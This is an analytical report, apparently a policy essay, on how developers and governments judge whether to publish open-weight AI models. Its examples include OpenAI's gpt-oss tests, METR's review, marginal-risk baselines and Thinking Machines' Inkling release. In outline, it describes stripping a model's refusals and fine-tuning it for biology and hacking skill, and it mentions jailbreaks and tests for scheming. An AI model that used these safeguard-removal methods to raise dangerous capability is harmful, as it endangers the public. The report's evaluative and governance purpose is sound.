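The proposal's most serious weakness, which Thinking Machines admits, is that it does not yet define what evidence it requires. The company also hasn't settled how uncertainty should affect the decision or how to measure readiness, and it plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later. Until it does, almost any result could count as support for the next step, and the developer that wants to take that step would be judging the results.

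Readiness is especially easy to overstate because no single test measures it. A developer could count how many critical systems still have a known flaw a month after the fix comes out, or test whether defenders with early access catch a simulated attack. It could also cite a few grants and partnerships and declare the world ready. The count or the test would constrain a release decision if the developer named the figure it needed before collecting the data.

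In the company's defence, it applied the principle to models that were not at the frontier. It published its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models, and it says its approach will have to change as its models become stronger. An unfinished standard does less harm with weaker models, but it would be a poor basis for publishing a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

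### Who produces the evidence

A standard that follows test results gives a lot of power to whoever runs the tests. The developer usually knows the model best and can test it before anyone else, but it wants to publish. Outside evaluators have less at stake, though they depend on the developer for access. A government can avoid both problems if it can get the model before release and has the staff to test it.

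The US government has been moving towards such tests. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

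The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open models came with the detailed framework, which officials showed to companies at the White House on August 4. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported the exemption that day, citing two people familiar with the discussions. Axios gave a fuller account, citing several people briefed on the meetings. It reported that the framework defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. The framework also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, confirmed the exemption through three sources of their own.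 All these reports rely on anonymous accounts because the White House did not publish the framework.

The exemption soon looked unstable. Sources who knew about the meeting told the Daily Signal that officials were already considering whether to include open models. Just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), WIRED reported that officials would include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the WIRED story, defines that threshold as matching Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A White House official expected the change within months. If open models trail by four to seven months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, one would first match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November.

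According to the same summary, some officials hesitated because they feared that business customers would avoid open models if only closed ones could get government approval, which would discourage American companies from making open models. They also recognised that a 30-day test could slow development. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended flexibility more generally. According to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese account drawing on American reports, he argued that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing any formal process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

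Cairncross has a point about speed, but a flexible rule can still be public. The White House had still not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it now covered open models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the tests themselves might need to be classified, but told the Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Secrecy also favours the companies that officials invited to the preview. The preview largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and those developers would have to plan for a review whose terms they had not seen.

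The framework is also a weak release standard because Trump's order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. If the government found an open-weight model dangerous, it could warn the developer, but the order gives it no power to stop the release. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. For an open model, officials would also need a version with its refusals removed.

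Proposals differ on who should be in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Nolan (2026) that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent body modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator. This approach would give companies a large say in the reviews. A civilian agency would make the evidence easier for outsiders to challenge. An industry body might attract better technical staff, but developers would again be helping to judge their own models.

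None of these arrangements would easily reach the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some of these models anyway. It has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Defenders can learn from such evaluations what to prepare for, and other developers can use them as a point of comparison. But when evaluators work from the public download, their findings come too late to affect the decision to publish that model.

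## Testing a deliberately fine-tuned version before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can retrain the model before they use it. OpenAI therefore tested the version of gpt-oss that it published in August 2025 and also copies that it had retrained for harm, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning.

### Why refusal tests are not enough

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how reliably a model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. gpt-oss does well by this measure. OpenAI reports in the model card that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, gave no unsafe answers on a standard set of requests for help with violent wrongdoing. When testers combined requests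 about violence with known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), about 98% of its answers were still safe.

These figures apply only to the model as OpenAI published it. Wallace and colleagues further trained a copy with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

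One of the biology tests shows how much ability a model's refusals can hide. It consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20%, according to OpenAI. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained copy scored higher than the experts.

The problem seems to get worse as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models with and without their safeguards in two open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous ability widened with size. Refusal tests are therefore most misleading for the largest models, which usually could also do the most harm.

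Developers can't determine from refusal tests whether a model's weights are safe to publish. The tests are still worth running, because many people will use the model unchanged, and a school or hospital needs to know how it behaves.

### How malicious fine-tuning works

The developer plays the part of an attacker before any real attacker has the weights. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. It picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and decides what skills, data and computing budget the imagined attacker has.
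2. It trains a copy of the model to stop refusing.
3. It trains the copy further on the dangerous subject, or on harmless material that calls for the same skills.
4. It gives the copy tools that an attacker would use, such as a web browser or a command line, and often several attempts at each task.
5. It tests the copy and compares the results with a threshold, preferably one that it set beforehand.

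Leaving out a step can change whether a model passes. For example, a hypothetical model might have to score below 50% on a test of dangerous skill to be released. The version meant for release scores 4% because it refuses almost every question. The score rises to 36% without refusals, 43% after training on the subject, and 52% when the model can also use a browser. A developer that stopped after removing the refusals would publish the model, believing it was comfortably below the threshold.

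Wallace and colleagues point out that many of the skills behind dangerous abilities also have good uses, so someone who fine-tunes a model for general science or security work could make it more dangerous by accident.

The test also leaves the developer with a model more dangerous than the one it plans to publish. OpenAI did not release the retrained weights and described its procedure only in outline.

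### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, puts the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. An attacker at the top of OpenAI's budget range could pay for that, so it would mostly be a lack of data and know-how that kept the attacker from building a comparable model.

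OpenAI tested for dangers in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. Its framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left that out because gpt-oss was not close to the High level and more fine-tuning seemed unlikely to get it there. Biology was the more pressing of the two areas tested. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI announced that it was treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology.

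OpenAI made several retrained versions. One had only its refusals removed. A biology version also practised researching questions with a web browser and trained on biology material, some of it from experts. A cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system or decoding a file to find hidden text. It had a command line with standard security tools, and a browser that blocked sites containing the answers. OpenAI did all this with the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, a system few attackers could match.

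The team mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a stronger hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals. It also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already publicly available.

The table gives the main results from the paper and the model card. OpenAI used a slightly different version of the model for each.

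| Test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile of experts); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert); 54% (a stricter expert baseline) | Below both, and below o3 |
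| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below the experts, and below o3 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None; OpenAI expects a professional to solve most | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on emulated computer networks | None; OpenAI expects a professional to solve all | 0% without hints, like every model tested |

The retrained model was good at answering written questions about biology but much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI also ran four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The model's average score on these was about the same as o3's, but SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth after a wider assessment that included manual testing.

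The extra training made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the margin of error of the original model's score. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much because the retrained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing its tools, or abandoning working approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking. None of the team's several other methods for improving the model's performance raised the score by more than four percentage points.

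An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and then estimated what more attempts would achieve. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a challenge once will probably misunderstand it again. Wallace and colleagues therefore used this formula, which gives the percentage of challenges solved:

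$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here α accounts for the similarity between attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones. The team estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

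Small gaps between scores mean little in this study. Some of OpenAI's published 95% confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, especially in cyber. The cyber intervals should be even wider, because they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores and so cover only 90%. OpenAI scored models on only 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench, so by the usual formula a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The human baseline is the 80th percentile of just 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of two or three people. OpenAI's conclusion is more believable because it rests on several tests rather than one.

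The Safety Advisory Group placed the retrained model below High based on this evidence. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI also considered how people might misuse the model, which safeguards were available, and other factors.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had found the right rule: the retrained model must stay below High, and it must not be substantially more dangerous than what is already available. But he added that OpenAI must have been prepared to stop the release if the results had been different. Outsiders cannot check whether it was, because OpenAI did not publish the scores that would have counted as High.

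### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method before the release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published the most detailed account (METR, 2025) in October, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the model.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. The preliminary results and transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. This was a good time to ask for advice, because OpenAI had not yet run the main experiment on gpt-oss, and it took the reviewers' feedback into account when it did. OpenAI limited the advice to better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities and to additional tests. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days.

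METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, so a fault in ProtocolQA could have changed whether o3 was rated High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again.

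OpenAI also added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, to focus its attack on the retrained model's main weakness. It created TroubleshootingBench, a similar test whose procedures are not available online, and reported more clearly which failures were refusals and which showed a lack of ability. These changes made the study considerably better, because without them OpenAI would have put less effort into the skill that kept the model below the experts.

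OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. Across all reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. It declined, for example, to use "best-of-N" on every test. In this method, the model produces several candidates and the best one is kept for the next step. OpenAI expected little gain from this and was probably right, since a version of the method had helped only slightly in the cyber tests, but it was judging the strength of its own attack.

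OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to give clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

Without the criteria, readers cannot tell what some of the scores mean. On the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the retrained model beat the 80th percentile of experts but did not beat the experts' most common answers, so whether it passes depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. OpenAI also describes the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile.

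For outsiders, the best evidence that the retrained model was below High is that it generally did no better than o3. But if OpenAI was wrong when it earlier judged o3 to be below High, it may well have been wrong about gpt-oss too. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought that the release made people safer on balance. Greenblatt still saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in hindsight, turn out to have been High.

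METR would ideally have developers publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers show any updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them. This would mostly prevent developers from adjusting a threshold to fit a result. People outside OpenAI cannot know whether a threshold it registered privately constrained its staff.

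METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI did not ask it to assess whether the thresholds were valid, or what an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker could do. METR's example of such an actor is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says this did not change its conclusions. But at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. The reference was in METR's discussion of the criteria for High, the point on which it was least satisfied, so readers know less about that point than METR does.

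### What a failed attack proves

If a developer manages to retrain its model past the threshold, it knows that others with similar means could do the same. It learns less from a failed attempt, and how much it learns depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if success was possible.

Suppose a developer estimates, before testing, a 20% chance that an attacker with a given budget could push its model past the threshold. If its own team has an 80% chance of finding a way when one exists, a failed attempt lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the team has only a 30% chance, a failed attempt lowers the estimate to about 15%, and the developer has learned very little.

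OpenAI's attempt was probably a strong one by this standard. The company had better training software than almost any outsider, tried several methods, and took advice on which parts of the attempt to strengthen. A criminal group with less money and skill would have had trouble doing better with the tools available in August 2025. The study provides much weaker evidence about what a government could do if it spent ten times as much.

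The biology result is also more informative than the cyber result. The biology training clearly worked, since scores rose substantially on many tests, but the model still could not match experts at finding errors. The cyber scores hardly changed. Wallace and colleagues think this is because gpt-oss had already had extensive general training and had little left to gain. That is plausible, but a weak training method would have produced the same result. OpenAI could have distinguished the two explanations by applying the same method to a model with known room for improvement and checking whether its score rose.

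The team acknowledges other reasons it may have fallen short of the maximum. The training data was fairly small and patchy. The cybersecurity data included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was simple, whereas other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several AI agents.

Some harmful abilities also depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and an attacker might add knowledge by training the model on the kind of material that OpenAI filtered out. Some evidence indicates that this would not bring quick gains, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose original training included about twice as much biology data. This also suggests that the filtering achieved little.

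Tse and colleagues say that worst-case testing with fine-tuning is necessary before publishing weights, but they want developers to also consider other ways a model could be changed, such as editing the weights directly.

The best score a developer gets from malicious fine-tuning is a lower bound on what the weights allow, because somebody with better data, more money or a better idea could exceed it, and methods improve after release. It is still a higher and more realistic bound than the score of the released version.

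Malicious fine-tuning therefore gives a firmer reason to withhold a model than to publish one. A developer can commit in advance to withhold the weights if the retrained version reaches the threshold. If it falls short, somebody still has to decide whether the fine-tuning was strong enough and whether the gap below the threshold is big enough. In cyber, these decisions were fairly easy for gpt-oss, which could not complete a single practice network attack unaided, but they will be harder for later models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

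### Who can run such a test

Removing refusals takes relatively few resources, and Dombrowski and colleagues have published their toolkit so that others can measure what a model does without its safeguards. Training a model for a dangerous ability takes many more. Besides computing power, OpenAI needed specialists to prepare data and questions, 19 scientists with PhDs to set the human baseline for ProtocolQA, and another 12 for TroubleshootingBench. It described the imagined attacker's budget only roughly and left more detailed cost estimates for later.

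A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford a few million to attack it, but a university group or a small start-up usually cannot. A small developer's weaker attack would also be poorer evidence of safety, because a well-funded attacker could easily outdo it. This matters little if the model is far less capable than the strongest open models. A small developer with a strong model would need to arrange help from an outside evaluator or a government before publishing.

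Few developers have described a test like OpenAI's. The closest is the one Thinking Machines ran on its Inkling models. The company published the larger model in July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. It credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing. The Inkling versions without refusals gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models give.

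But Thinking Machines describes training only for compliance, not for skill in biology or hacking. In the invented example above, compliance training alone would produce a score closer to 36% than to 52%. For a model stronger than Inkling, the company would also need to train for those skills, which is more expensive.

OpenAI did not repeat its own test for gpt-oss-safeguard, a later set of open-weight models that it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because it had added no biology or cyber data. This seems fair, since an attacker could just as well start from the original gpt-oss. The argument would be much weaker for a new version with better general reasoning, even if its developer had added no biology data.

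Outsiders can run such tests after a model is public. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes one on Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had relied on leaving viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard, but fine-tuning on viral sequences improved the model's predictions about viruses.

Other developers have been slower to adopt the method. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Mowshowitz complained that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly consider malicious fine-tuning before publishing their models. DeepSeek's newer policy of testing without its online safeguards is an improvement, but turning off those safeguards would not by itself remove the refusals trained into the weights or show what further training could add. If Z.ai follows the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, it will have to run worst-case fine-tuning tests on its own releases.

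For now, the tests depend largely on developers' willingness to run them, which can change. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, praised the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss and for sharing which outside recommendations it had followed. But in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Adler also said that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept that commitment, and had quietly removed it a few weeks after he pointed this out.

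## Comparing a model with those already available

Malicious fine-tuning gives a developer an estimate of what attackers could do with its model. How much that matters depends on what they could do without it. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because other open models already offered about as much help with biology. This kind of comparison estimates marginal risk, the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

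$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The marginal risk of a release is the change it makes to expected harm, which is negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. The definition of marginal risk in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allows for a decrease, and the report describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by this measure.

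The idea entered the debate about open models through a Stanford policy brief of December 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set it out in full and turned it into a method with six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
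2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but leave out the fact that the same information is on the internet.

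They also worked through two cases, with opposite results. They found that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune such a model on a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there were already victims. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had similar tools and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model. This second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date even if it was correct, and two years later Mythos Preview put the assumption behind this one in doubt.

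Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete way to decide on a release. It does not weigh the benefits against the risk or account for what is lost by withholding a model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The method has also not become routine; Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

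### Choosing the baseline

Anyone estimating the harm that would occur without a release has to decide what attackers would use instead. In the invented figures below, a small criminal group has a 12% chance of carrying out a certain attack with a new open model.

| What the group would otherwise use | Chance of success with that | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 10 points |
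| A hosted model with working safeguards | 5% | 7 points |
| The best existing open model | 11% | 1 point |
| A stronger hosted model whose safeguards the group can get past | 16% | Nothing |

The new model is the same in every row of the table. A developer that wants to publish it will prefer the comparisons in the bottom rows. Those are also the realistic comparisons if the group has those options, since it would use the best tool it could get. The comparison with web search shows how much AI as a whole has added to the danger. Comparisons with a hosted model depend heavily on its safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the safeguards work.

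*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently say which kind they use. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

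A developer also has to state the increase in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

It is less clear whether the baseline should include models that competitors are about to publish. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, a developer could argue that its own release adds only two months of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

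A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects this way of thinking. It gives the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of another equally careless laboratory would not excuse it. That is right, but the marginal risk in this example is not small. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first. A second open model adds little risk only if the people who misuse it would otherwise have done the same harm with something else.

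*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when a company whose competitor has weaker safeguards can weaken its own without adding much risk. The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. For the added risk to be small, attackers have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know or can always switch, and think it unlikely that combining models brings no advantage, because different models have different strengths. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, also tend to grow with the number of users, whether or not a similar model exists. A well-known company's release could therefore add more risk than expected from its test scores.

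### The decision to publish Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on July 15, 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' internal tests covered weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply what they knew in realistic settings. The tests also covered a wide range of other harmful requests, and used text, image and audio prompts in 17 languages to pair harmful requests with similar but harmless ones. The company reports that the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

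The four outside organisations each tested a different subject. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open models, but the company had only one outside opinion on weapons and hacking because only FAR.AI was assigned those subjects.

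The versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also remained comparable to existing open models, so Thinking Machines judged that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient". It therefore also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its capacity for customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. Accessibility is a concern with the second release, Inkling-Small, because it offers nearly the same general ability on a quarter as many chips. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 chips. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), also from Thinking Machines, lists 180 gigabytes, or one chip,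 for the smaller model, which scores 40% on a general index to Inkling's 41%. But DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size as Inkling-Small, also scores 40%, which supports the company's view that Inkling-Small added little.

There is less data for comparing models on sound. On one audio test, Inkling-Small scored 54.9%, while MiMo V2.5, the only open model from another maker with a score in the card, got 30.4%. The Inkling models may well be ahead of other open models at understanding sound, but they produce only text, so any lead probably matters little for the gravest dangers.

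Inkling's general scores make the company's conclusion believable. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, beat Inkling by 82.7% to 63.8% on a test of command-line work and by 62.1% to 54.3% on a difficult programming test. However, Thinking Machines published no scores from its tests on weapons and hacking, didn't name the models it compared Inkling with in those tests, and didn't say how large an increase would be "material". Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding behind its decision.

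This comparison also relies on other developers' decisions to publish. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's testing centre, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. If Z.ai was wrong to publish GLM-5.2, a later model that equals it would still pass.

### How fast the baseline moves

The best measurements of what open models can already do are in cyber. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the institute tests an open model, finds an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

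On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

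AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, and when a model gets stuck, the evaluators cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 by a different method. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and analysed the scores with item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

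$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates model abilities and task difficulties together from all the scores, then scales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger has ten-to-one odds of success, or about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

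The formula gives each model a single ability, so a model that is unusually good at one kind of attack can look average. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. This probably made little difference to the cyber results, since the model never refused in a separate trial of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks. In biology, CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were right. A developer could not use those results to show that its own model adds nothing to the biological abilities already available.

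Models that appear a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months earlier, scored 57.2%. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

Within months, open models made up much of the difference. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it still completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had typically stalled around step 11. In November, Moonshot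 published the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, using a separate index from the research group Epoch AI.

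A low price adds to a model's risk, but test scores do not measure price. According to AISI, Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one, cost $0.28 on short tasks that both always solved. The same budget would pay for about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for each one with Opus 4.5.

In July, a developer that applied Thinking Machines' test to hacking could have published a model about as capable as GLM-5.2. By the end of November, it could have published one as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro under the same test. DeepSeek's policy also permits more capable models as stronger open-weight models are released, because it uses the strongest existing one as a baseline.

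### How small steps add up

Suppose a test measures how often a model completes attacks on a practice network, and the best open model scores 10%. Every developer follows a rule that it may publish a model scoring no more than six points above the best existing open model. One developer publishes a model that scores 15%, which becomes the new baseline, and another then publishes one that scores 20%. If each later release also adds five points, the tenth will score 60%, and all ten will have complied with the rule.

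The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says developers must not base open releases on comparison with their previous open releases, and calls the practice "a slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that total risk could rise this way without anyone detecting it.

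Measurement error makes the steps harder to notice. On CAISI's set of 285 hacking challenges, each model's score has a standard error of about three points. If two models truly differ by five points and evaluators treat their scores as independent, they would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. A developer could therefore honestly report "no significant increase" at most steps of that size.

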